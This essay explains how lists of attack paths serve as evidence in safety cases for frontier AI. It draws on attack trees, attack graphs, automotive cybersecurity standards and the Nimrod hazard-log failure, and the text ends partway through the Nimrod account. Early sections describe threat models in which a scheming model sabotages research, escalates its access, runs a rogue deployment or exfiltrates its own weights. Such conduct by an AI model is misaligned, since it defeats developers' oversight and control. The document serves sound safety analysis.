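# Attack-path enumeration as evidence in safety cases against misaligned models

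## What is a safety case, and where does a list of attack paths enter it?

Attack-path enumeration is the practice of listing the ways an adversary could get from its starting position to its goal. Each attack path is a sequence of steps, such as obtaining a password, logging in to a server and copying a file. Computer security specialists draw up these lists with human intruders in mind, often using diagrams called attack trees and attack graphs. AI developers have begun to do the same for their own models. They suppose that a model has bad aims and list the ways it could help cause a catastrophe from inside the company that built it.

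A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The list of attack paths serves as part of that evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) traces safety cases to industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car making, and notes that they now appear in the safety policies of leading AI developers. Much of the current vocabulary for AI safety cases comes from *Safety Cases*, in which Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) worked out how a developer could argue that its systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

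Practice still lags behind the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether safety cases are the right approach for a technology that changes this fast.

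### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) defines the standard parts of a safety case in a worked example about hacking. A claim is a statement about the world. Claims near the top of the case are too broad to check directly ("this model cannot give cyberattackers meaningful help"), while those near the bottom are narrow enough to test ("this model did no better than an apprentice on a set of tasks about finding software flaws"). Evidence is whatever supports the narrow claims, such as test results, proofs, expert opinion or outside reviews. An argument is the reasoning that connects one level to the next.

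That template relies mainly on two kinds of argument. Decomposition breaks a broad claim into claims about its parts. For example, a safety case can argue that there is no unacceptable cyber risk by listing the critical ways such risk could arise and showing that none of them is unacceptable. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar and easier to measure, as when a failed test stands in for a failed attack. Decomposition needs a side-claim that the breakdown is comprehensive, and substitution needs one that the test resembles the real thing. A specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in a safety case is called a defeater, and Goemans and colleagues want authors to write the defeaters down.

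Clymer and colleagues count a system as "acceptably safe" if the estimated probability of catastrophe during a set period of use is below some threshold, and give 0.1% as an example. Goemans and colleagues prefer a threshold stated in words, because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one for frontier AI. Given that difficulty, the numbers below are meant to show how the parts of an argument fit together, not to measure risk.

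### Why use inside the company matters

Internal deployment means the use of a model inside the company that made it, often with access to code, computers and research. Much of the literature counts only systems available to the developer alone. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does privileged work within the company, such as AI research, generating training data or running safety tests, even if the public can use the same model. The wider definition is better for this subject because public access to a model doesn't reduce the damage it can do inside the company.

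An AI company's own staff usually get its strongest models first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement on 7 April. OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before release, though such periods have since tended to shorten. While a model is used only internally, few outsiders can examine it, but it may have access to training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it).

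A model can also influence its successors by writing training data, grading other models' outputs or maintaining the training code. Anthropic (2025), in a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, judged that a substantial fraction of the total catastrophic risk comes from use within Anthropic. It reasoned that models get many of their most powerful permissions there first, that large-scale computing power is easiest to obtain there, and that interference there could do the most to change the course of AI development.

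Testing before deployment can miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff saw during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, which the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from what it had learned, and then restored limited access. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* included a separate set of safeguards for internal deployment, between those for research and those for external release.

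California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Delaney and colleagues point out that both laws leave developers wide discretion over what a report contains.

### The misaligned model and what it might do

A misaligned model is an AI model that pursues aims its developer did not intend and would reject. It is more worrying if it hides those aims. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "scheming" for the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. A scheming model might behave well whenever it suspected a test, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it looks. A developer can assume for the sake of argument that its model is scheming, and ask what would happen.

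Three harms come up repeatedly, and one is sabotage of research. Sabotage is harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative and that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic chose the term partly to exclude lesser faults such as flattery. In research, a model could deliberately do safety work badly, a little at a time, tamper with a few experiments whose results matter, or slip harmful examples into a successor's training data.

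Another is escalation of access, where a model gains permissions or freedom from oversight that nobody meant it to have. The extreme case is a rogue deployment, in which a copy of a model runs outside the developer's safety measures. Such a copy could run unmonitored on the developer's own machines and make other kinds of sabotage easier.

The last is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control. To keep running, the copy would have to pay for computing power or steal it. If it did, it would also be a rogue deployment, but an external one that the developer could no longer switch off.

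None of these three outcomes is itself a catastrophe, but Anthropic treats them all as sabotage in the broad sense because each could create the conditions for a catastrophe later. This makes a safety case easier to write, since it is easier to reason about whether a model could copy a file out of a data centre than about whether it could disempower humanity through some unknown chain of events. However, the case then relies on a prior judgement that serious harm would have to pass through one of these intermediate outcomes, or something much like them.

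### Incapable, contained or trusted

Clymer and colleagues describe four types of safety argument and illustrate the first three with ways to show that a robber will not steal a diamond. An inability argument claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed, like a robber who is an infant and cannot walk. A control argument claims that monitoring and restrictions prevent the harm, as jail stops a capable robber. A trustworthiness argument claims that the model could cause the harm but would not, like a robber firmly committed to the law. The fourth type is deference, in which humans rely on the word of AI advisers who have earned credibility. Clymer and colleagues expect deference to matter only for much more powerful systems.

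This is also roughly the order in which developers will rely on these arguments. Inability arguments are the easiest to make and can be very strong, but they will stop holding as models improve, because a model that could do half of the economy's mental work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. Developers will then have to rely on control arguments, and eventually on trust arguments, which Clymer and colleagues thought required fundamental scientific advances.

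Balesni and colleagues fitted the same ideas to scheming. They write the risk as a product:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes an unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

A developer can argue that any of the factors is small. The first is small if the model lacks the situational awareness or strategic reasoning that scheming requires. The last is small if a scheming model would still be too weak to do the harm, or if control measures would stop it. The middle factor concerns alignment, that is, whether the model has the aims its developer intended. Balesni and colleagues accept evidence of alignment only in a supporting role, because they consider the science too immature to be the main basis of a safety case.

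Lists of routes belong mainly to the last factor. Clymer and colleagues begin both inability and control arguments with a red team, a group that thinks like an attacker and identifies strategies the model could use to cause the unacceptable outcome. The team then designs safer stand-in tasks for those strategies and checks whether the model can do them, even after extra training meant to bring out the ability. In a control argument, the team also assumes that the untrusted model will pursue its best available strategy, and must show that this strategy fails against the safeguards in place. A trust argument doesn't need the list in the same way, because a model that would not attempt harm would not attempt it by any route. The safety case therefore depends more on the list when the developer is less confident in the model's aims.

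### Three claims

Using a list of routes in a safety case is an instance of decomposition. The broad claim is that the model will not cause a catastrophe, and the parts are the routes by which it could. Goemans and colleagues attach two conditions to the breakdown of overall risk in their template: it must include all the major risks, and risks that are acceptable one by one must also be acceptable together. Carried over to routes, this gives an argument that needs three claims:

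1. The list covers the routes that matter.
2. For each listed route, something blocks it or makes it unlikely.
3. The risk that remains is acceptable in total.

Most of the visible work goes into the claim about each listed route. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the speaker recalls that the team wrote a couple of pages for each of its nine pathways, explaining how the evidence showed that the pathway's risk was low. Anthropic uses "pathway" to mean a broad class of harmful outcome, which is coarser than an attack path.

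Clymer and colleagues give "unlikely" a more exact sense by considering a developer that shuts down all its systems as soon as it catches one serious attempt. The risk is then the probability that an attempt succeeds before any attempt is caught. If attempts are independent and the model keeps trying, that probability is P(success) / [P(caught) + P(success)]. For example, if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a 90% chance of being caught and a 9% chance of failing unnoticed, the model succeeds before being caught about 1.1% of the time. Clymer and colleagues warn that real attempts would not be independent, since a model that fails unnoticed may learn about the safeguards. They suggest giving the model practice attempts in testing to account for this.

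The claim about the total is mostly arithmetic, but it can fail even when every route passes on its own. Nine routes at 0.05% each come to as much as 0.45%, well over a limit of 0.1%. Combinations also matter. Clymer and colleagues have developers look first at what each part of the system could do alone and then, separately, at what many parts could do together, for example by making many attempts at once so that nobody has time to react.

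That leaves the claim that the list covers the routes that matter. This is the completeness claim: the claim that a list leaves out no route that matters. Let R₁ to Rₙ stand for catastrophe by each of the n listed routes, and U for catastrophe by a route that nobody listed. Then:

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(R₁) + … + P(Rₙ) + P(U)

Evidence that a particular route is blocked lowers one of the R terms but does not change U. A guard who tests the lock on every door in a floor plan learns nothing about a door the plan omits, however often the tests are repeated. The completeness claim therefore needs its own evidence about how the developer made the list and why that method would have found the routes that matter.

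"Red teams will inevitably miss threat vectors", Clymer and colleagues write, so they ask only that the red team be sufficiently competitive with the model at finding strategies. The team has some advantages, since it knows the countermeasures, can try repeatedly, and can use AI help of its own. But a sufficiently capable model might still devise a plan that the team never considered.

Some evidence also applies to attack paths missing from the list. If a model is poor at any long and complicated task, or cannot hide what it is doing, both listed and unlisted paths are less likely to succeed. Anthropic took this approach in its pilot report, arguing that its evidence would largely address any pathway that posed a severe risk, without arguing that its list of pathways was sufficient. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on general facts about the model and its safeguards, which have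 to be re-established for each more capable model.

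## How do attack trees and attack graphs list the paths to a goal?

Safety engineers were listing the ways a system could fail before computer security specialists began listing the ways an intruder could get in. The engineers usually use a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. The nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 (NASA, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, 2002). Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) then wrote the *Fault Tree Handbook* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and it became the leading guide to fault trees.

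Attack trees replace the failures in a fault tree with an attacker's actions. Attack graphs also record what each action makes possible next, so a computer can work out the attack paths from a description of the system.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

The University of Nottingham's *fault tree analysis presentation* gives the example of a fire protection system that fails to respond to a fire. This happens if the water system doesn't start or if the detectors miss the fire. The water system doesn't start if its nozzles are blocked or its pump fails. The detectors miss the fire only if the heat detector and the smoke detector both fail.

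In the diagram, an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. The four failures at the bottom are basic events, which the analyst doesn't break down further.

A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the unwanted event and contains nothing unnecessary. The fire system has three:

- the nozzles are blocked
- the pump fails
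- the heat detector and the smoke detector both fail

A failed pump and a failed smoke detector would also disable the system, but that set isn't minimal, because the pump failure is enough by itself. The list shows that the system still works if only one detector fails, but not if the pump fails.

The word "cut" has nearly opposite meanings in fault trees and attack graphs. A cut set in a fault tree is a set of failures that brings the system down, while a cut in an attack graph is a set of steps whose removal stops the attacker.

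### Opening a safe

Schneier, a security specialist, filed a patent application on attack trees in December 1996. The idea became widely known through a magazine article three years later, in which Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, used the example of a safe. Part of the tree looks like this:

- Open the safe (OR)
  - Pick the lock
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe badly, so that it is easy to open later
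  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find it written down
    - Get it from the owner (OR)
      - Threaten the owner
      - Bribe the owner
      - Eavesdrop (AND)
        - Listen to a conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination in it

The attacker's goal is at the top of an attack tree, and each level below it gives ways to achieve the level above. The analyst assigns a value to each item at the bottom, called a leaf, and then works out the values higher up by rule. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible when any of its children is, and an AND node only when all of them are. With Schneier's sample values for opening a safe, the only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

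Costs combine similarly. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, because the attacker needs only one, and an AND node costs the sum of its children, because the attacker needs them all.

Schneier works through the OR rule for attackers who have no special equipment. Their cheapest attack is a $20,000 bribe. This is also the cost of the whole goal, because bribery is the cheapest way to get the combination from the person who knows it, which is the cheapest way to learn it, which is the cheapest way into the safe. If the owner of the business paid that person more, so that a bribe would have to be $80,000, the cost of the goal would rise by only $40,000, to $60,000, because the attacker would switch to the next cheapest method (presumably, Schneier says, hiring thugs to make threats).

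*Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) illustrates the AND rule with a thief who wants to watch someone type a password. The thief must approach the victim, make small talk and observe the keystrokes. If each step costs 5, and the first two form a subgoal of preparing the victim, the subgoal costs 10 and the whole attack costs 15.

Analysts can give each leaf several values and combine them, for example to find the cheapest legal attack. Which attacks matter depends on the attacker. Schneier notes that organised criminals might resort to blackmail, but bored graduate students probably won't. A tree can also show that people are worrying about the wrong thing. In Schneier's tree for the email encryption program PGP, breaking the encryption is one of the less attractive options, because it is much easier to record what the victim types.

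The method for building an attack tree is informal. An analyst tries to think of every attack on the goal, repeats this for each subgoal, and then gives the tree to someone else to add more attacks, possibly over several months. Schneier admits that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack".

### What a tree means

Schneier didn't define exactly what a tree stands for, and Mantel and Probst (2019) report that other researchers criticised the resulting ambiguity. Mauw and Oostdijk supplied a definition. An attack tree stands for a list of attacks, and each attack is a collection of leaves that together achieve the goal. Three rules produce the list:

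1. A leaf gives one attack with one step.
2. An OR pools the attacks of its children.
3. An AND takes one attack from each child and merges them, in every possible combination.

An intruder must steal the key, force the lock or pick the lock, and then open the door. The OR node gives three attacks with one step each. The AND node adds "open the door" to each of them: {steal key, open door}, {force lock, open door} and {pick lock, open door}. Mauw and Oostdijk's main example, a tree of ways to get a free lunch, contains six attacks.

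Two trees that look different can therefore represent the same set of attacks. In the password example, the small talk could go under preparing the victim or under collecting the password, and the list would still contain the same single attack. The definition also ignores the order of the steps, which matters when a defender wants to know how early an alarm would sound.

Under these rules, you add the branches' attack counts at an OR and multiply them at an AND, so a fairly small diagram can produce a very large list.

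Passing values up the tree avoids writing out that list. Mauw and Oostdijk worked out when this shortcut gives the same answer as the full list. The main condition is that the AND rule distributes over the OR rule, as multiplication does over addition. The cost of the cheapest attack meets this condition, as do the minimum skill an attacker needs and the greatest damage an attack could do.

The tree and the list of attacks can give different costs for defending against every attack. A defender can stop one attack by blocking the step that costs least to block, and the list method adds up these costs over all the attacks. Suppose that it costs 3 to keep the intruder from opening the door, and 4 each to prevent the theft, the forcing and the picking. Working up the tree gives the true cost of 3, the smaller of 3 for the door and 12 for the other three steps together. Working from the list gives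 3 for each of the three attacks, or 9, because it counts the same defence three times. An estimate that goes through attacks one at a time can fail to account for a step they share.

### Probabilities and shared causes

Analysts often want the probability of the event at the top of a tree. If the events p₁ to pₙ below a gate are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one doesn't change the chance of another, the rules are:

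P(all of them happen) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P(at least one happens) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose the fire system's nozzles are blocked 1% of the time, its pump fails 2% of the time, and each detector fails 10% of the time. Both detectors fail together 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The whole system fails with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 4%.

Now suppose the two detectors share a power supply that fails 5% of the time and disables both. Each detector still fails 10% of the time overall, so testing them separately would show no difference. But both now fail together about 5.3% of the time instead of 1%, and the system fails about 8% of the time. The AND rule underestimated the risk because it treated the detectors' failures as independent, when many of them came from the shared power supply.

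Attackers create shared causes too. One stolen password may give access to several systems, and one careless administrator may have switched off several alarms. Lippmann and Ingols (2005), in *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, call independence an "unlikely assumption" when they discuss a tool that depends on it. Whether or not events are independent, the chance that all of them happen is at most the smallest of their probabilities, and the chance that at least one happens is at most the sum of those probabilities. A cautious analyst can use these limits, but takes no credit under the first for a second layer of defence.

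### From trees to graphs

Attack trees work well when one person can think through the whole problem. This is harder for a computer network, where a flaw that looks harmless on one machine may matter only in combination with a flaw on another. An attack graph represents these combinations as states or facts linked by the steps an attacker could take between them. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (Konsta, Spiga and colleagues, 2023) explains that a tree has a single goal and no loops, while a graph can have several goals and can return to an earlier point.

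Drawing such graphs by hand is slow and prone to error. *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (Sheyner, Haines and colleagues, 2002; reprinted in Longstaff and Wing, 2004) presents an influential early tool for drawing them automatically. The tool uses model checking, in which a program explores the states a system can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds. Engineers had used model checking to find faults in computer chips and communication protocols.

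The user describes the machines, the services they run, their known flaws and which machines can connect to each other. The user also describes each kind of attack step by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. Finally, the user states a property that should always hold, such as "the intruder never controls the database machine". If the property is false, an ordinary model checker returns one counterexample, which amounts to one attack. Sheyner and colleagues changed the program so that it returns all of them:

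1. Find every state that the intruder can reach from the start.
2. Discard the states from which the intruder can no longer reach the goal.
3. Keep the steps that link the remaining states.

The resulting graph provably contains every attack possible in the model of the system, and no dead ends. The proof doesn't cover attacks that rely on a flaw nobody entered into that model.

The test network had two machines behind a firewall and an intruder outside. The intruder wanted full control of the second machine, which ran a database, without setting off an alarm system that watched traffic from outside but not traffic between the two machines. The intruder could use four kinds of attack step. In one successful attack, the intruder took over the first machine, used it to make the second machine trust the first, logged in to the second and then gained full control of it.

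Describing this small network took 91 yes-or-no variables, which allow 2⁹¹ states in principle. Only 101 of those states were reachable, and the tool finished in about five seconds. Sheyner and colleagues then added two machines, four kinds of attack step and more flaws. The graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 links, and the tool took two hours. Model checking took only five minutes of that, and building the graph took most of the rest.

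### Using a graph to choose defences

A defender needs more than a list of attacks to decide what to fix. Sheyner and colleagues tested sets of defences by deleting the steps they would block from the graph and checking whether the intruder could still reach the goal. In the small network, the intruder could reach the database without the first step, the attack on the remote login service, but only by setting off the alarm. The intruder needed all three of the other kinds of step, so blocking any one of them would keep the intruder from the database.

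An algorithm can quickly find a set of defences with no unnecessary members, but no known algorithm finds the smallest possible set quickly in every case. Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002), in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, proved that finding the smallest set is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which is to choose the fewest items that include at least one from each of many sets. Here each set holds the steps of one attack, and the chosen items are the steps to block.

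Sheyner and colleagues also calculated the intruder's chance of succeeding undetected, assuming that the intruder always makes the best available choice. They arbitrarily assigned detection rates of 80% for the attack on the login service, 50% for the step that creates trust, 95% for the remote login and 20% for the final step. The intruder's best plan was to take over the first machine and do everything else from there, where the alarm system could not detect it. This left only the 80% risk of detection from the initial attack on the login service, so the chance of success was 20%.

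They then compared two improvements. An alarm on the database machine itself would lower the intruder's chance of success to 16% (0.2 × 0.8), and an alarm on traffic between the two machines would lower it to 2.5%. The second figure matches the success rate of an attack straight from outside (0.5 × 0.05), which the intruder previously had no reason to prefer. The original plan would now succeed only 0.5% of the time (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05). As with the bribe, a defender who looked only at the original plan would underestimate the intruder's remaining chance of success, in this case by a factor of five.

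### An attacker who never loses ground

The method took two hours for five machines, so it seemed unlikely to be practical for a company with thousands. Each node in this kind of graph describes the entire network at one moment, so the number of possible nodes can double with every yes-or-no fact added to the description.

Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002), in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, assumed monotonicity, which means that a step can add to what the attacker has but never takes anything away or rules out another step. The order in which the attacker gained things then doesn't matter, so the graph needs one node for each fact, such as "the attacker has user access to machine 2", instead of one for each state of the whole network. They calculated that the larger example from Sheyner and colleagues would need at most 229 nodes. Wachter (2023), in *Graph Models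 for Cybersecurity*, treats the distinction between graphs of whole states and graphs of dependencies between facts as one of the main divisions in the field.

The search program starts with the facts that are true at the beginning and applies every attack step whose conditions are met. It adds the results to the list of facts and repeats until nothing new appears. Since facts are never removed, the number of rounds can't exceed the number of facts. On a version of the small test network with 60 facts and 30 possible steps between particular machines, there were three minimal attacks, which together used only eight of the steps. The attacks were three, four and five steps long, and only the one with four steps avoided the alarm.

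The assumption that an attacker never loses ground isn't strictly true. The attack on the login service, for example, crashes that service, which ought to count as lost ground. Ammann and colleagues answer that an attacker who has just gained full control of the machine can usually restart it, and they had found no attack that fit the assumption worse than cases like this. However, they don't model an attacker who is caught and shut out, and Lippmann and Ingols point out that the method can't represent attacks that knock out a service or rewrite a firewall's rules. Most of these simplifications are safe for a defender because they give the attacker more freedom than a real one would have, but leaving out firewall changes can hide a path that exists.

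### MulVAL

Ammann and colleagues expected their method to suit networks of tens or hundreds of machines. In March 2005, Lippmann and Ingols found that no published system had analysed more than 20 machines, whereas a large organisation might have 10,000 to 100,000. They also found that analysts usually had to enter the conditions and effects of each attack by hand. One researcher reported that the work took between ten minutes and two hours per flaw.

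Later that year, *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) dealt with much of both problems. The tool takes in reports from a scanner on each machine, public databases of known flaws, the firewall settings, a list of users and a policy on who may access what. It turns these into logical facts and applies a fixed set of rules to derive new ones. Under one rule, if a machine runs a program with a certain kind of flaw, and an attacker can reach that program over the network, then the attacker can run code on the machine with the program's permissions. Like Ammann and colleagues, Ou and colleagues assume that attackers never lose capabilities they have gained, so the tool adds facts but never removes them.

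The output is a list of policy violations, with a trace of how each could happen. In one simulated case, the path crossed three machines, so a flaw report on any one of them would not have shown it. The attacker took over a web server, used it to take over a file server, and tampered with programs stored there. When someone on a workstation ran one of those programs, the attacker gained access to the workstation as well.

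Ou and colleagues also ran the tool on part of a real network with seven hundred users. The scanner found four known flaws on the workstations, but only one led to a violation. An attacker could exploit the other three only with an account on the machine, and the administrators trusted everyone who had one. After they patched the flaw that led to the violation, the tool showed that they could leave the other three unpatched and avoid restarting the workstations.

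These are the sizes and times that the researchers reported:

| Work | Network | Size of the graph | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheyner and colleagues | 3 machines, 4 kinds of attack step | drawn from 101 reachable states | about 5 seconds |
| Sheyner and colleagues | 5 machines, 8 kinds of attack step | 5,948 nodes, 68,364 links | 2 hours |
| Ammann and colleagues | the same 5 machines | at most 229 nodes | not given |
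| Ou and colleagues (MulVAL) | 200 machines | not given | 0.22 seconds |
| Ou and colleagues (MulVAL) | 1,000 machines | not given | 3.85 seconds |
| Ou and colleagues (MulVAL) | 2,000 machines | not given | 15.8 seconds |

The comparison is somewhat biased in MulVAL's favor. MulVAL ran on a faster computer, its larger test networks were artificial and repetitive, and its times exclude scanning, which took about four minutes per machine (though many machines can be scanned at once). But these differences are far too small to explain the gap in running times. MulVAL is faster mostly because it doesn't try to represent every state of the network.

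MulVAL can also test a network against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. It assumes a flaw in each program in turn and checks for violations. For 1,000 machines running 20 programs, this took 12 seconds, and trying every pair of programs took 273 seconds. MulVAL could analyze only 169 of the 202 known flaws (84%) that its source listed for the Red Hat operating system.

In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) extended MulVAL to produce "logical attack graphs", which link each thing an attacker could gain to the facts about the network that make it possible. The size of these graphs grows polynomially with the size of the network rather than exponentially.

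### Thirty options and 59,049 paths

Even a compact graph can contain a huge number of paths. *Scalable Security Model Generation and Analysis Using k-importance Measures* (2013) points out that evaluating security path by path in a logical attack graph still means examining exponentially many paths.

An attacker who has to pass through ten stages in order, with three options at each, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible paths, even though there are only 30 options to describe. An eleventh stage with three options would raise the number of paths to 177,147. It would also make the attacker's job harder, so the number of paths is a poor measure of danger.

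The number of paths a defender has blocked is just as misleading:

| Defence | Options blocked | Paths left |
|---|---|---|
| Block one option at every stage | 10 | 1,024 |
| Block two options at every stage | 20 | 1 |
| Block all three options at one stage | 3 | 0 |

Removing 59,048 of the 59,049 paths in the second case still leaves the attacker a way through, while the defender in the third case keeps the attacker out with much less work.

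A program can find out whether any path exists without listing them all. It tests the options at the first stage until it finds one that works, then does the same at each later stage. This is called a reachability check, and here it needs at most 30 tests. If the program reaches the end, it has found a working path, which proves that the system is vulnerable. If it gets stuck, all three options at some stage are blocked. Those three options form a cut, a set of steps that includes at least one step from every path. A reviewer can therefore confirm that no path exists by checking only those three blocks.

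Real defences are rarely perfect, but the probability calculation doesn't require a list of paths either. If each option works 10% of the time, independently of the others, the attacker passes a given stage with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and passes all ten with a probability of about two in a million. That estimate would be far too low if the stages could fail from a shared cause. Given a 1% chance that the attacker held a master password that opened every stage, the overall risk would be at least 1%, nearly 5,000 times the calculated figure.

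Listing individual paths is still useful for deciding where to put alarms, estimating what an attack would cost, and explaining a weakness to whoever has to pay to fix it. But in a safety case, a cut is usually better evidence for the claim that no attack gets through, because a cut that holds would block every path in the model, even if there are too many to list.

Blocking the paths in an attack graph does nothing about routes the graph leaves out. Lippmann and Ingols describe a published analysis in which removing one file-copying program from a web server appeared to protect the machine behind it. The graph was correct for the steps it contained, but an attacker on that server would have had several other ways to copy a file.

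## How have other industries used such lists as evidence?

Engineers were putting lists of dangers into safety cases long before anyone wrote a safety case for an AI model. Feakins dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The lists usually contain hazards, or potential sources of harm, such as a fuel line close to a hot pipe. Engineers record each hazard and what anyone has done about it in a hazard log. In the safety case, they then argue that every hazard in the log is under control.

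### "All identified hazards"

Engineers often draw this argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) calls the most common notation for safety arguments. A GSN diagram has labelled boxes for goals, strategies and solutions, which correspond to claims, arguments and evidence. Other boxes hold context, such as a reference to the hazard log, and assumptions, which the author asks the reader to accept without evidence.

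Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Patterns*, give a simplified argument for an imaginary control system. It runs roughly as follows:

- The control system is safe
  - The engineers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced all identified hazards
    - Hazard H1 can no longer occur
    - Hazard H2 has a probability below one in a million per year
    - Hazard H3 has a probability below one in a thousand per year
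  - The developers built the software with a degree of care that matches the hazards

The top claim is about the whole system, but the claim below it covers only the hazards that somebody identified. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) reproduces a later version of the same example from the GSN standard, which adds the assumption "All hazards have been identified". The conclusion now follows, but the assumption is the hardest claim to establish, and GSN does not require evidence for assumptions.

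Graydon points out that GSN's official definitions don't make clear what an author commits to by attaching a hazard log as context. The reference may only identify the list the author means. But the argument fails unless the list is complete and correct, so a reader may take the reference as a claim that it is, even if the author never argues for its completeness.

Kelly and McDermid wrote a template for British safety rules that require an operator to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until any further reduction would be disproportionately expensive. The template sorts the identified hazards into intolerable, tolerable and negligible, and treats each group differently. If the hazard log has never contained an intolerable risk, a safety-case author can support the claim "No intolerable risks present in system" just by pointing to the log, which treats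 the lack of an entry as evidence that no such risk exists. Kelly and McDermid warn about mistakes in defining the categories and in deciding when to stop reducing a risk, but not about hazards missing from the log.

Even a requirement for completeness can include the same qualification. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, expects a "complete" safety case to analyse normal operation and faults in "all identified states" of a facility. "Identified" is an honest qualification, and an engineer could hardly sign a stronger claim. But a manager who reads only the top box of the safety case diagram will see a claim that the system is safe, without that qualification.

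### Attack paths in cars

The closest precedent for using attack paths as evidence comes from the car industry. ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard published in 2021, covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, summarise its method for analysing threats and assessing risk. The main steps are:

1. Identify the assets worth protecting, such as the software in a controller.
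2. Describe threat scenarios in which someone compromises those assets.
3. Rate the impact of the damage.
4. Find attack paths that would bring about each threat scenario.
5. Rate the feasibility of each attack path.
6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value, and decide what to do about it.

In a guide to this part of the standard, the Taiwanese vehicle industry association TTVMA defines feasibility as how easy it is to carry out an attack path successfully. Analysts base the rating on the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the system that the attacker would need, and on the window of opportunity, according to *Attack Path*, a glossary entry by the software vendor itemis.

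The manufacturer writes a "cybersecurity goal" for a risk it decides to reduce and a "cybersecurity claim" for one it decides to share or accept, as Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues explain. The word "claim" is narrower here than in a safety case. The results go into a cybersecurity case, which argues that the vehicle or component is secure enough.

The standard leaves much of the method to the manufacturer. Kayashima and colleagues note that it requires companies to identify threat scenarios and rate feasibility but names no specific methods. Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who assess companies against the standard, had to judge a variety of approaches because it gives recommendations for the ratings but doesn't specify exactly how to determine them.

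It does require completeness in a limited sense. The manufacturer has to check the analysis against the "item definition", a description of the part of the vehicle under study, including its interfaces. An analysis can pass this check and still miss an attack path through a channel or interface that the description omits. The provably complete attack graphs of Sheyner and colleagues had the same limit, since they covered only the flaws that someone had entered.

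The list needs to include the easiest attack path, but not every path, because the easiest path sets the rating for the whole threat scenario, as at an OR node in an attack tree. If a team finds five paths and the easiest is of medium feasibility, missing twenty others of low feasibility would not affect the rating, but missing one of high feasibility would make it too low.

This tolerance shrinks as defences improve. If the team makes all five paths very difficult, any forgotten path of medium or even low feasibility becomes the attacker's best option. The final rating, made after the manufacturer has added its defences, therefore depends more on the list being complete than the first rating did.

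### Hazard H73

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct in a compartment low in the fuselage. The aircraft's safety case had listed this fire hazard.

The executive summary of Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), describes how the safety case went wrong. It is reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified.

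At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression that the task was properly complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The Ministry of Defence's project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated one of them, H73, "Tolerable".

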